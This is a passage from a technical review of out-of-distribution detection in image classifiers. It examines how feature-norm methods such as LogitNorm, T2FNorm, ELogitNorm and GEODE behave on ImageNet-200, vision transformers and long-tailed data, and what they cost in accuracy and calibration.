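Abrahao also argues theoretically that no single standard score can detect both near-OOD and far-OOD images under complete neural collapse. By this argument, scores based only on the norm should fail on far-OOD images, because those images should have feature vectors as long as those of familiar images. In Abrahao's own ordinary network, however, the far-OOD vectors were about 24% shorter. Haas and colleagues also got AUROCs above 95% on house numbers using the norm alone, so the argument doesn't fit these networks well.

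The conflict can also be avoided in practice. Combining outlier exposure with GEODE improved all three scores, although Abrahao reports the combination's KNN AUROC as 94.79% in one table and 91.02% in another. ELogitNorm improved both MSP and KNN on CIFAR-10 without using any outliers.

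## Large datasets, transformers and rare classes

The evidence that short feature vectors indicate unfamiliar images comes mostly from small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR, where every class has the same number of images. The link is weaker on larger datasets and in transformers. When some classes are rare, the norm also depends on how common a class is.

### ImageNet-200

Abrahao compared GEODE and LogitNorm with ordinary training on a ResNet-18 and ImageNet-200. The table gives near-OOD AUROC for seven scores, including ASH, which prunes and reshapes the features before scoring:

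| Score | Ordinary | GEODE | LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 83.34% | 82.28% | 81.02% |
| Energy | 82.50% | 81.56% | 29.67% |
| ODIN | 80.27% | 77.93% | 78.80% |
| KNN | 80.40% | 80.59% | 78.15% |
| ReAct | 81.87% | 80.62% | 26.53% |
| ASH | 82.38% | 81.13% | 57.88% |
| SCALE | 84.84% | 83.48% | 74.03% |

GEODE does worse than ordinary training on six of the seven scores, although it trained for 200 epochs and the ordinary network for 90. Its gain of 0.19 points with KNN depends on the baseline, since Ding and colleagues report 81.57% for KNN after ordinary training. On far-OOD images, GEODE loses about one point with each of the three scores Abrahao reports (MSP, energy and KNN).

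Abrahao attributes the ImageNet-200 result to weaker neural collapse, because the number of classes is closer to the number of features. But 200 equally spaced class means need only 199 dimensions, and ResNet-18 features have 512, so there is room for a full collapse. Abrahao doesn't report how far the features had collapsed. GEODE's advantage had already almost vanished on CIFAR-100, so the ImageNet-200 result may continue that trend.

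LogitNorm's energy score tends to rank unfamiliar images above familiar ones. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 70.33%, so the score still carries information. An unsuitable temperature could well be the cause. Abrahao computes the energy score at T = 1, where the mean logit can outweigh the norm, and more classes make this worse. Suppose a familiar image has a logit norm of 2 and an unfamiliar one a norm of 1. Each has one high logit and 199 equal low ones, with a mean of zero. At T = 1, adding 0.02 to every logit of the unfamiliar image gives it the higher energy score. At T = 0.1, the same change has little effect.

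The other scores fit this explanation. MSP and ODIN, which ignore the mean logit, still work on the LogitNorm network, while ReAct, which normally uses the energy score, also fails. SCALE uses the energy score too, but it first enlarges the features, which acts much like lowering the temperature, and it reaches 74.03%. The temperature doesn't explain why unfamiliar images would have higher mean logits in this network. Testing the energy score at a lower temperature would settle the question, but Abrahao reports no such result.

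### Partial and full normalisation

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* also finds that ImageNet-200 behaves differently from CIFAR-10, this time with networks that had ordinary training. Its detector, FOLD, measures how sharply the energy score curves as the features change. For a linear last layer, the curvature works out as

Σ_c p_c ‖w_c‖² − ‖Σ_c p_c w_c‖²

This is the spread of the weight rows around their average, with each row weighted by its class probability. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and higher values indicate unfamiliar images. A long feature vector pushes nearly all the probability onto one class, so the score falls towards zero whatever the image shows. FOLD therefore shortens the vector first:

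h̃ = h / ‖h‖^α

Setting α = 0 leaves the vector alone, α = 1 gives every vector length 1, and values in between shrink long vectors more than short ones. With α = 0.2, for example, norms of 20 and 15 become 11.0 and 8.7, so their ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.26. The paper applied the same step to other scores. AUROC, averaged over all the OOD sets, was:

| Training data | Score | None (α = 0) | Partial | Full (α = 1) |
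|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FOLD | 89.72% | 92.42% | 92.46% |
| ImageNet-200 | FOLD | 87.81% | 88.65% | 62.23% |
| ImageNet-200 | Energy | 87.51% | 87.38% | 64.92% |
| ImageNet-200 | MSP | 87.41% | 88.31% | 87.65% |

On ImageNet-200, partial normalisation helps FOLD slightly, while full normalisation removes most of its signal. The paper concludes that the norm carries useful information on complex datasets and that full normalisation discards it.

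The MSP results make this doubtful, because the MSP does slightly better with full normalisation, which discards the norm, than with no normalisation. A more likely cause is the particular length that full normalisation imposes. Vectors of length 1 give small logits, which spread the probability almost evenly over 200 classes. FOLD's score is then nearly the same for every image, and the energy score has the same problem as with LogitNorm. The MSP still ranks images by how far their largest logit exceeds the others. Giving every vector a greater length, such as 20, would separate the effect of discarding the norm from the effect of making the vectors short, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

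Partial normalisation also shortens every vector, so some of its benefit may come from a better temperature. Fitting a single temperature, which preserves relative differences in norm, raises the MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-200 from 87.41% to 87.97%, more than half the gain from partial normalisation.

### Layer normalisation in transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and processes them together. Most ViTs apply layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, just before the last linear layer. For a vector x whose entries have mean m and standard deviation s, the i-th output is

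γ_i · (x_i − m) / s + β_i

where training sets the gains γ_i and shifts β_i. If all the gains are 1 and the shifts 0, every output has the same norm, √p for p features. A ViT-B/16, a common medium-sized model, has 768 features, so the norm would always be 27.7.

For example, (5, 3, 1, −1) has mean 2 and standard deviation 2.24, and LayerNorm turns it into (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34), with norm 2. A vector a tenth as long, (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1), gives the same output. With other gains and shifts the output norm can vary, but multiplying the input by a positive number still has no effect, apart from that of a tiny constant that programs add to avoid dividing by zero. The classifier therefore receives no information about the vector's length before LayerNorm, much as if T2FNorm had left its normalising step on at test time.

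Abrahao tried to work around this by applying GEODE's loss to the features before LayerNorm. The classifier still received the normalised features, so shortening an outlier's vector without changing its direction couldn't lower the network's confidence. A detector would benefit only if it used the norm measured before LayerNorm.

GEODE's ViT-B/16, trained on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, reached an AUROC of 67.85% on near-OOD images and 65.62% on far-OOD images. Abrahao says GEODE doesn't improve on an ordinary ViT here, but trained no ordinary ViT for comparison and calls the result a qualitative diagnostic. The only comparison is with a ResNet-18, which reached 88.03% and 90.73%. The ViT also classified only 74.43% of familiar images correctly, compared with 95.06% for the ResNet-18, so poor training alone, rather than LayerNorm, could explain its weak detection. Fine-tuning a pretrained ViT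 with and without GEODE would be a much better test.

### Large pretrained models

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) examined 44 public ImageNet models, including many transformers. In many of the models whose feature norms they plotted, images from NINCO, one of OpenOOD's near-OOD sets, had longer feature vectors than ImageNet images. This happened with and without pretraining on a larger dataset. Synthetic noise usually gave short vectors. Müller and Hein point out that the earlier evidence for short OOD vectors came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time.

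They also found that norms varied widely within and between classes in three of the four ViT-B/16 models they compared, so Abrahao's statement that LayerNorm makes the norm nearly constant doesn't hold for every ViT. LayerNorm's learned gains and shifts could produce this variation.

A short vector can even make an unfamiliar image look familiar. Müller and Hein studied the Mahalanobis distance, which for a class with mean μ_c is

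(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The matrix Σ describes how features vary around their class means, averaged over all classes. The detector measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest class mean and accepts the image as familiar if that distance is small enough. On SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, it accepted 58.2% of NINCO images, and it systematically accepted those with short feature vectors.

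Müller and Hein then rescaled the NINCO vectors without changing the ImageNet ones. The detector accepted none of the NINCO images when their vectors were doubled in length, and all of them when the vectors were halved or shrunk further, down to zero.

They attribute the link between norm and distance to large differences in average norm between classes. The number of features probably also contributes. By the definition of Σ, training images in a model with 1,024 features have an average distance of 1,024 from their own class mean, because small deviations in every direction add up. A zero vector has no such scatter, so by this measure it can be closer to a class mean than a typical member of the class is.

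Their remedy is to scale every feature vector to length 1 after training, before estimating the means and Σ. The table gives FPR95, averaged over five OOD sets:

| Model | Raw features | Normalised features |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ViT-B/16, "augreg" | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-B/16, "augreg2" | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive | 95.5% | 44.5% |
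| Average of 44 models | 42.5% | 34.9% |

Normalisation helped 41 of the 44 models. On SwinV2-B, the detector failed ten of the 17 noise tests without normalisation and none with it. Two of the three models it did not help are ViTs trained with augreg, a tuned combination of image augmentation and regularisation, and their norms already vary little. The augreg2 model was fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights as the augreg ViT-B/16, but with a different learning rate and different augmentations. Its norms vary widely, and its raw-feature FPR95 is twice that of the augreg model. The norm's behaviour can therefore depend on fine-tuning details unrelated to OOD detection.

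These results show that a large network may lack the gap in norm that small networks have even without training designed to shorten the vectors of unfamiliar images. None of the models here had such training, so the results don't show that it would fail at this scale. They also suggest that shortening these vectors could make a raw Mahalanobis detector worse, though it should help a detector based on the norm itself.

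There seems to be no published test of train-time feature normalisation, as in T2FNorm, on ImageNet-1K or on a large pretrained model. The closest experiments differ in important ways:

- ELogitNorm, which Ding and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, normalises logits instead of features and uses a ResNet-50.
- The supervised contrastive ResNet-50 learned by comparing the directions of vectors, but Müller and Hein didn't test its feature norm as a score.
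- Ye and colleagues showed that their background penalty lowers the norms of real OOD images, but only on the 100 classes of ImageNet-100.

When reviewers asked for results on a ViT, Ding and colleagues replied that this would require retuning every baseline and that no training-time method in OpenOOD had used a ViT.

### Rare classes

Real datasets often have a few common classes and many rare ones. Peng, Chen and Gu (2026), in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, measured average feature norms in networks trained on unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The norms rose from the common classes to the rare ones. In the networks they plot, the average for the rare classes was 1.13 to 1.49 times that for the common ones.

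That difference is as large as the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images in many ordinary networks. Suppose familiar images have an average norm of 10 in a common class and 13 in a rare one. An unfamiliar image that resembles the rare class might have a norm of 10.8, which is the rare class's average divided by 1.2. Judged by its norm, it would still look more familiar than a typical image of the common class. A single threshold high enough to reject it would also reject many familiar images of common classes.

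Peng and colleagues call the pattern an artefact of unbalanced training but don't trace its cause. Logit adjustment may contribute in some of the networks, since it requires larger raw logits for rare classes and longer feature vectors are one way to produce them.

A feature vector's norm depends partly on how often its class appeared in training, and the loss probably determines whether common or rare classes get longer vectors. In a small experiment by Draganov and colleagues, where the loss ignored feature length, common classes had longer vectors. If T2FNorm behaves the same way on unbalanced data, familiar images from rare classes would have short vectors and the detector would tend to reject them.

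To remove this influence, Peng and colleagues also normalise the features after training and then compute a Mahalanobis distance. They compare a separate Σ for each class with one shared by all classes, because a rare class has too few images for a reliable estimate of its own. AUROC for a network trained with cross-entropy and logit adjustment was:

| Features | Σ | Unbalanced CIFAR-10 | Unbalanced CIFAR-100 |
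|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | One per class | 46.49% | 50.40% |
| Raw | Shared | 45.39% | 54.81% |
| Length 1 | One per class | 77.65% | 71.95% |
| Length 1 | Shared | 85.67% | 78.35% |

Sharing Σ hardly helps when the features aren't normalised, whereas normalisation alone adds 31 points on CIFAR-10 and 22 on CIFAR-100. Class frequency can't explain all of this gain, because normalisation also helped Müller and Hein's detector on ImageNet, where the classes are nearly balanced. The plain energy score already reached 85.06% on the unbalanced CIFAR-10, so much of the gain there comes from repairing a distance score that had failed. The repaired score reached only 63.47% on an unbalanced ImageNet-100 with the same kind of training.

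Peng and colleagues didn't test the norm itself as a familiarity score, so the number of errors caused by its link with class frequency remains unmeasured. Representation Norm Amplification used the norm to detect unfamiliar inputs well on unbalanced CIFAR-10, even for the rarest classes, but it needed thousands of real outliers in training.

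## What the methods cost in accuracy on familiar data

Representation Norm Amplification classified unbalanced CIFAR-10 more accurately than ordinary training did, but most of the other methods leave accuracy about the same or lower it slightly. Papers differ in their networks, code and training length, so each figure below is comparable only with ordinary training in the same row:

| Source | Training data and network | Ordinary | LogitNorm | Other method |
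|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WRN-40-2 | 94.75% | 94.69% | – |
| | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 95.01% | 95.14% | – |
| | CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 94.55% | 94.37% | – |
| | CIFAR-100 | 75.23% | 75.12% | – |
| Regmi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.79% | 94.13% | T2FNorm: 94.94% |
| | CIFAR-10, WRN-40-2 | 94.72% | 94.38% | T2FNorm: 94.44% |
| | CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 94.94% | 94.05% | T2FNorm: 94.62% |
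| | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 77.02% | 75.85% | T2FNorm: 76.42% |
| | CIFAR-100, WRN-40-2 | 75.30% | 74.79% | T2FNorm: 75.51% |
| | CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 76.51% | 76.50% | T2FNorm: 76.06% |
| Ding and colleagues, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, 100 epochs | 95.06% | 94.30% | ELogitNorm: 94.47% |
| | CIFAR-10, 200 epochs | 95.10% | 94.83% | ELogitNorm: 95.11% |
| | CIFAR-100, 100 epochs | 77.25% | 76.34% | ELogitNorm: 76.67% |
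| | CIFAR-100, 200 epochs | 77.47% | 76.06% | ELogitNorm: 77.37% |
| | ImageNet-200, 90 epochs | 86.37% | 86.04% | ELogitNorm: 86.39%; outlier exposure: 85.82% |
| | ImageNet-200, 200 epochs | 86.58% | 86.41% | ELogitNorm: 87.12% |
| Haas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 60 epochs | 89.8% | – | Normalised features: 92.6% |
| Abrahao | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.22% | – | GEODE: 95.05%; outlier exposure: 94.24% |
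| Shin and Chung | Unbalanced CIFAR-10 | 72.7% | – | Representation Norm Amplification: 78.7% |

The GEODE figure is for the adaptive target alone, without the term that increases the feature norm of familiar inputs. Most of the gain in the last row probably comes from logit adjustment, which reached 77.3% by itself.

The Objectosphere results give only a lower limit on accuracy, because Dhamija and colleagues counted the familiar images that the network both accepted and classified correctly. That share reached 97.9% on digits, so the method did not seriously reduce accuracy there, but the shares on CIFAR-10 were too low for the limit to be useful.

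### Which differences exceed the noise

Wei and colleagues averaged five runs, as did Regmi and colleagues, and Ding and colleagues averaged three, but none of the three papers reports how much accuracy varied between runs. Abrahao also gives no spread for these accuracies, some of which may come from single runs.

Two of the papers trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with the same starting learning rate and weight decay, so comparing their results shows roughly how much accuracy varies between similar set-ups. Their averages differ by 0.27 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.23 on CIFAR-100 for ordinary training, and by 0.17 and 0.49 for LogitNorm. A gap of up to about 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, or half a point on CIFAR-100, could therefore come from chance or small differences in set-up. T2FNorm's lead of 0.15 points with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is within that range and amounts to 15 of the 10,000 test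 images.

By this standard, many individual rows are inconclusive, but LogitNorm is less accurate than ordinary training in 15 of its 16 rows. If LogitNorm had no effect on accuracy, we would expect this in about eight. The average drop is roughly 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100. Wei and colleagues say that LogitNorm maintains accuracy, which fits the networks they tested, where the largest drop was 0.18 points. Ding and colleagues call the drop in accuracy clear, and on CIFAR-100 they found drops of 0.91 and 1.41 points.

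T2FNorm lowers accuracy less, if at all. Accuracy rose in two of six rows and fell in four, with an average drop of 0.2 points across all six. T2FNorm was more accurate than LogitNorm in five of the six. Its largest drop, 0.60 points for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, is only just above the yardstick.

Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by 0.98 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on ImageNet-200, so it probably does reduce it slightly when the classes are balanced. But it raised accuracy on unbalanced CIFAR-10. GEODE's drop of 0.17 points is too small to count as a loss.

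### How training length changes the comparison

ELogitNorm lowers accuracy on CIFAR less when training runs longer. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.59 points less accurate than ordinary training after 100 epochs, but the gap had vanished after 200. Doubling the schedule raised its accuracy by 0.64 points, while ordinary training gained only 0.04. On CIFAR-100, the gap shrank from 0.58 points to 0.10. ELogitNorm seems to learn more slowly and then catch up.

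Ding and colleagues say that ELogitNorm has the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it leads only at 200 epochs, and by 0.01 points. Their detection results on CIFAR come from the 100-epoch schedule, so ELogitNorm's detection gains came with a loss of about 0.6 points in accuracy. Longer training would probably recover the accuracy, but it might also change detection.

Slow learning explains LogitNorm's lower accuracy less well. With longer training, the accuracy gap shrank from 0.76 to 0.27 points on CIFAR-10 but grew from 0.91 to 1.41 points on CIFAR-100, because LogitNorm's own accuracy fell there.

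In experiments by Haas and colleagues, whether normalising features appeared to raise or lower accuracy depended on the training schedules compared. After 60 epochs, their ResNet-18 with normalised features reached 92.6% accuracy, 2.8 points above ordinary training for the same time. Ordinary training for 350 epochs reached 93.7%, 1.1 points above the 60-epoch normalised network. The first comparison suggests that normalisation speeds up training. The second would make the method appear to reduce accuracy, but the normalised network had about a sixth of the training. Their ResNet-50 with normalised features reached 94.1% after 100 epochs.

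### Temperatures and penalties that hinder training

With LogitNorm, a large τ keeps the training logits small and the probabilities nearly equal, so the vector p − e_y in the gradient is almost the same for every image of a class. For logit vectors of equal length, the gradient's size then depends mainly on sin θ, where θ is the angle between an image's logit vector and the best direction for its class.

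This makes training inefficient. In a ten-class network, an image at 30 degrees is always classified correctly, while one at 150 degrees is always misclassified. Both angles have a sine of 0.5, so training pushes the two images equally hard. At τ = 0.04, the first image would already have a probability above 0.999 and almost no gradient, so training could concentrate on the second.

A very small τ causes the opposite problem. If the correct logit in a two-class network leads by 0.01 after scaling to length 1, the loss is 0.58 at τ = 0.04 but only 0.00005 at τ = 0.001. With the smaller value, training stops moving an image away from the boundary once it is barely on the right side, which leaves little margin for slightly different test images. Regmi and colleagues saw accuracy fall substantially at both extremes of T2FNorm's temperature.

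The LogitNorm networks all used a temperature τ of 0.04, but Wei and colleagues name that value only for CIFAR-10. A poorly chosen temperature may therefore explain some of the accuracy LogitNorm loses on CIFAR-100.

A strong logit penalty can hinder training much as a large τ does, because both keep the logits small. The mild feature penalty in the *T2FNorm* supplement did not affect accuracy.

Ding and colleagues blame LogitNorm's lower accuracy on features that vary in too few directions. This explanation is unconvincing for CIFAR-10, because ten equally spaced class means need only nine directions, and neural collapse also removes variation in the remaining directions.

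Their plots suggest another cause. On ImageNet-200, LogitNorm's validation accuracy was unstable during training, while ELogitNorm's was not. LogitNorm's loss doesn't depend on the size of the last layer's weights, W, so weight decay can keep shrinking them. Halving W doubles its gradient, which makes each step four times as large relative to W. The directions of the class weights could then change too much at each step. ELogitNorm's loss does depend on the size of W, which would limit the shrinking. Recording the size of W during training would test this explanation.

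### Whether outliers compete with familiar images

Outliers near a class boundary could lower accuracy by competing with real examples. Suppose some familiar images and outliers look the same to the network, and a share q of them is familiar. Outlier exposure wants equal probabilities for the outliers, so with equal weight on every image the loss is lowest at

p_c = q · π_c + (1 − q) / k

where π_c is the share of the familiar images that belong to class c, and k is the number of classes. The outliers add the same amount to every class, so the order of the classes doesn't change. With ten classes, q = 0.5 and familiar images that are 60% cats and 40% dogs, the probabilities are 0.35 for cat and 0.25 for dog. Cat still wins, but its lead has halved from 0.2 to 0.1.

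In an ideal network, then, this kind of competition lowers confidence without lowering accuracy. A real network has limited capacity and makes errors in its probabilities, and these errors can more easily change the predicted class when its lead over the other classes is smaller.

If the competition were the main cost, the outliers most similar to the known classes should do the most damage. Abrahao found the opposite on CIFAR-10:

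| Outliers used | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95.22% |
| Moderately similar | 1,289 | 87.93% |
| Similar | 15,526 | 93.68% |
| Most similar | 13,035 | 94.41% |
| All | 29,850 | 94.24% |

The most similar outliers lowered accuracy on familiar data by 0.81 points, and the next group lowered it by 1.54. The drop of more than seven points with the smallest group was probably due to a failed run rather than the usual effect of outlier exposure.

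Synthetic outliers show a clearer relation between amount and cost. Abrahao varied the number of shuffled feature vectors that GEODE makes for each familiar image:

| Shuffled vectors per image | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC (MSP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 95.12% | 88.31% |
| 0.05 | 95.05% | 89.42% |
| 0.2 | 94.82% | 89.12% |
| 0.5 | 94.41% | 88.54% |
| 1 | 93.87% | 87.91% |

Above 0.05, accuracy and detection get worse together, so more outliers don't buy better detection at the expense of accuracy.

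The steady fall is odd because the published loss averages over the shuffled vectors, so making more of them should make the penalty less noisy but not stronger. If the code instead divides the total by the number of familiar images, more vectors would strengthen the penalty, and at the usual ratio of 0.05 it would have only a twentieth of its published weight. That would also explain why GEODE shortened features much less than its targets require.

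### Accuracy and detection in 56 ImageNet networks

Accuracy and detection can also move apart without any norm regularisation. Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different training recipes. None of the recipes was designed for OOD detection. The table gives a selection, with AUROC averaged over all detectors and eight OOD sets:

| Training | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
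|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, strong attack | 63.94% | 80.26% |
| Adversarial, attack strength zero | 75.90% | 88.90% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 84.13% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 89.72% |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 78.18% | 87.29% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.65% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 74.33% |

Adversarial training uses images altered to fool the network, so training with an attack strength of zero is ordinary training. MixUp blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels. TorchVision 2 is a training recipe that combines both with other techniques. AugMix and PixMix alter images without mixing labels.

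Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, and then declined. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC, which can range from −1 to 1, was 0.38 below that level and −0.082 above it. Krumpl and colleagues call the second, very weak correlation highly significant. It could not be with only 56 networks, so they must have counted each network many times, once for each detector and type of OOD data.

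The decline is clearer when comparing individual training recipes than in the correlation. AugMix and MixUp have almost the same accuracy but differ by 5.6 points in AUROC, so accuracy can't be what lowers detection. The decline also depends on the detector, as SCALE and ReAct declined sharply under advanced recipes while GRAM, which uses feature statistics from several layers, hardly changed. The combination of recipe and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than the recipe alone (10%) or the detector alone (7%).

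The study also makes it possible to estimate how much a loss of accuracy lowers detection directly. A detector's AUROC is an average over familiar images that the network gets right and those it gets wrong:

AUROC = a · A_right + (1 − a) · A_wrong

Here a is the accuracy, and A_right and A_wrong are the AUROCs for the two groups. For the MSP, A_right was 90.72% and A_wrong was 67.70%, because the network is usually less confident when it is wrong. If both stay fixed, losing one point of accuracy lowers the MSP's AUROC by 0.23 points. For KNN, with 89.13% and 83.96%, it lowers the AUROC by 0.05 points.

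If the same rate applies to CIFAR-100, LogitNorm's 0.91-point drop in accuracy there would lower the MSP's AUROC by about 0.2 points. LogitNorm's near-OOD AUROC fell by 1.8 points in the same experiments, so most of that fall must have another cause.

### A trade-off without norm regularisation

Advanced recipes shorten feature vectors even though none of them aims to. Krumpl and colleagues found that the average norm fell from the original network to MixUp, then to CutMix and TorchVision 2. Features also varied less, and with TorchVision 2 far more of them were close to zero. With iNaturalist as the OOD set, FPR95 rose at every step:

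| Training | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.62% | 16.75% |
| MixUp | 57.70% | 40.46% |
| CutMix | 70.93% | 58.51% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.52% | 88.55% |

Mixed labels probably explain some of the shortening. If an image is 70% cat and 30% dog, cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, which needs a logit gap of only 0.85. Training on such images therefore lengthens the features less, much as a plain norm penalty would. Several other properties of the features also changed, so the shorter norms may not be what harmed detection.

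If a norm-regularised network detects unfamiliar inputs better but loses half a percentage point of accuracy, that is weak evidence that better detection must reduce accuracy. The loss may come from a poorly chosen temperature or a short training schedule. In the ImageNet study, networks with almost equal accuracy also differed far more in detection than a half-point difference in accuracy would explain.

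The choice of training recipe can reduce accuracy much more than norm regularisation does. Going back from the TorchVision 2 recipe to the original ResNet-50 recipe to improve detection lowers accuracy by 4.7 points. The study covers only one architecture in detail, but four ViT-B/16 models likewise had higher accuracy without better detection. Training the same network under a modern recipe with and without LogitNorm or T2FNorm would show whether norm regularisation can restore detection while keeping the extra accuracy. Mixed labels might interfere, because both methods would then have to fit blended images whose correct probabilities are far from 1.

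## Calibration, and inputs that change in appearance but not in class

A network can keep its accuracy and still attach the wrong probabilities to its answers. Detection needs only the right order of scores, whereas calibration needs the confidence to match the accuracy. Two invented classifiers, each tested on five familiar and five unfamiliar images, show how far apart these can be:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
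|---|---|---|
| Confidence on familiar images | 0.36, 0.33, 0.30, 0.27, 0.24 | 0.80 on each |
| Familiar images classified correctly | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Confidence on unfamiliar images | 0.18, 0.16, 0.14, 0.12, 0.11 | 0.80 on each |
| AUROC | 100% | 50% |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 70% | 0% |

Classifier A detects unfamiliar images perfectly, but its probabilities suggest that it is mostly guessing. Classifier B's confidence matches its accuracy exactly, yet it doesn't help detect unfamiliar images. ECE is normally computed only on familiar images, because an image of an unknown class has no correct answer among the classes the classifier can choose from.

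### LogitNorm's raw probabilities

Networks trained with LogitNorm, which removes the length of the logits from the loss, behave like classifier A. Wei and colleagues measured the ECE of their WRN-40-2 networks before and after fitting a temperature on held-out images:

| Training data | Temperature | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 3.20% | 66.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fitted | 0.66% | 0.41% |
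| CIFAR-100 | None | 11.69% | 70.45% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fitted | 2.18% | 1.67% |

The LogitNorm network classified 94.69% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. It can't be overconfident by more than about five points on average, so nearly all of its 67-point calibration error must be underconfidence. Subtracting that error from the accuracy gives an average confidence of about 28%, and the same subtraction for CIFAR-100 gives about 5%.

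Short logit vectors can't produce high probabilities. Suppose z has k entries and norm r, and its first entry is the largest. The average lead of that entry over the others is the dot product of z with the vector (1, −1/(k − 1), …, −1/(k − 1)), which has length √(k/(k − 1)). A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

average lead ≤ r · √(k/(k − 1))

The top probability is 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−lead_j)). For a given average lead, this sum is smallest when all the leads are equal. Therefore

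p_max ≤ 1 / (1 + (k − 1) exp(−r · √(k/(k − 1))))

With ten classes and LogitNorm's average norm of 1.48 on familiar images, the top class's average lead over the others is at most 1.56, so its probability is at most 1 / (1 + 9 × 0.210) = 0.35. A confidence of 0.95 would need a norm of about 4.9.

The 0.35 isn't a strict limit on the average confidence, because norms vary and longer vectors raise the average more than shorter ones lower it. Norms of 0.5 and 2.5 allow confidences of 0.16 and 0.61, which average 0.38. But the limit does explain why a network that is right 95% of the time gives such low probabilities.

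The training loss does not correct this, because it is computed on logits rescaled to length 25 (1/τ at τ = 0.04), which give sharp probabilities. Leaving out the rescaling at test time makes the average logit vector for a familiar input about 17 times shorter.

### What a fitted temperature repairs

Dividing the logits by a temperature of about 0.3 would raise the average norm from 1.48 to 4.9. An ordinary network has an average norm of 12.80, so it needs the opposite correction, a temperature of about 2.6.

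After these two corrections, the highest possible confidence at the average norms for unfamiliar images of house numbers would be 0.38 for the LogitNorm network and 0.90 for the ordinary one. Both networks could then be well calibrated on familiar images, but only the LogitNorm network would also have low confidence on typical house numbers. This is because a temperature doesn't change the ratio of familiar to unfamiliar norms, which is much higher for the LogitNorm network.

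Calibrating LogitNorm doesn't seem to harm detection either. In Regmi and colleagues' tests, fitting a temperature left LogitNorm's average FPR95 almost unchanged on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by 6.6 points on CIFAR-100.

Wei and colleagues conclude that LogitNorm gives better calibration once the temperature is fitted, by 0.25 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.51 on CIFAR-100. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of measured accuracy alone is about 0.2 and 0.4 points, so the two losses may well be equally good. It is safer to conclude that LogitNorm's very large calibration error before fitting is easy to remove, given labelled images from the same distribution to fit the temperature on.

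### ELogitNorm's calibration

ELogitNorm divides the training logits by D(h), the average distance from the feature vector to the decision boundaries. Ding and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each loss and measured ECE for three ways of scaling the logits at test time:

| Logits at test time | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 3.3% | 58.7% | 26.7% |
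| Divided by τ‖z‖ | 4.8% | 4.1% | 4.7% |
| Divided by D(h) | 23.3% | 52.3% | 1.8% |

Each loss works best with the scaling it had in training, and ELogitNorm's 1.8% is the lowest figure in the table. But cross-entropy has a far lower error than ELogitNorm when both use raw logits, and LogitNorm has a slightly lower one when both use LogitNorm's scaling. These figures contradict Ding and colleagues' claim that their method has the lowest error whatever the scaling. The comparison leaves out a fitted temperature, which brought both cross-entropy and LogitNorm below 1% in Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks.

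Dividing by D(h) to reach 1.8% also removes the influence of feature norm on confidence, apart from the effect of the bias. An unfamiliar image with a short vector then gets the same confidence as a familiar image with a long vector in the same direction. Keeping T2FNorm's normalisation on at test time made detection much worse for a similar reason. A user of ELogitNorm could compute the confidence twice, using raw logits to decide whether to reject an image and scaled logits to report a probability. With a single fitted temperature, one confidence would be enough for both, because the differences in length would remain.

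### What calibration requires when the appearance changes

Under covariate shift the classes stay the same, so each input still has a correct label, though the classifier may predict it less often. If blur lowers accuracy from 95% to 75%, average confidence should also fall to 75%. An average confidence of 95% would overstate the classifier's accuracy, and one of 20% would greatly understate it.

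Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove when a classifier stays calibrated under such a shift. At each confidence level, the average true probability of each class has to be the same for the original and the shifted images. The two sets of images needn't look alike overall.

To stay calibrated under blur, a classifier whose confidence is based on feature norm must be equally accurate on clean and blurred images with the same norm. Suppose it gets 95% of clean images right at norm 20 and 70% at norm 10, and its confidence matches these accuracies. Blur then reduces the norm of many feature vectors from 20 to 10. If the classifier gets 70% of those blurred images right, it remains calibrated. If it gets only 50% right, its confidence is 20 percentage points too high, even though the norm fell as it should.

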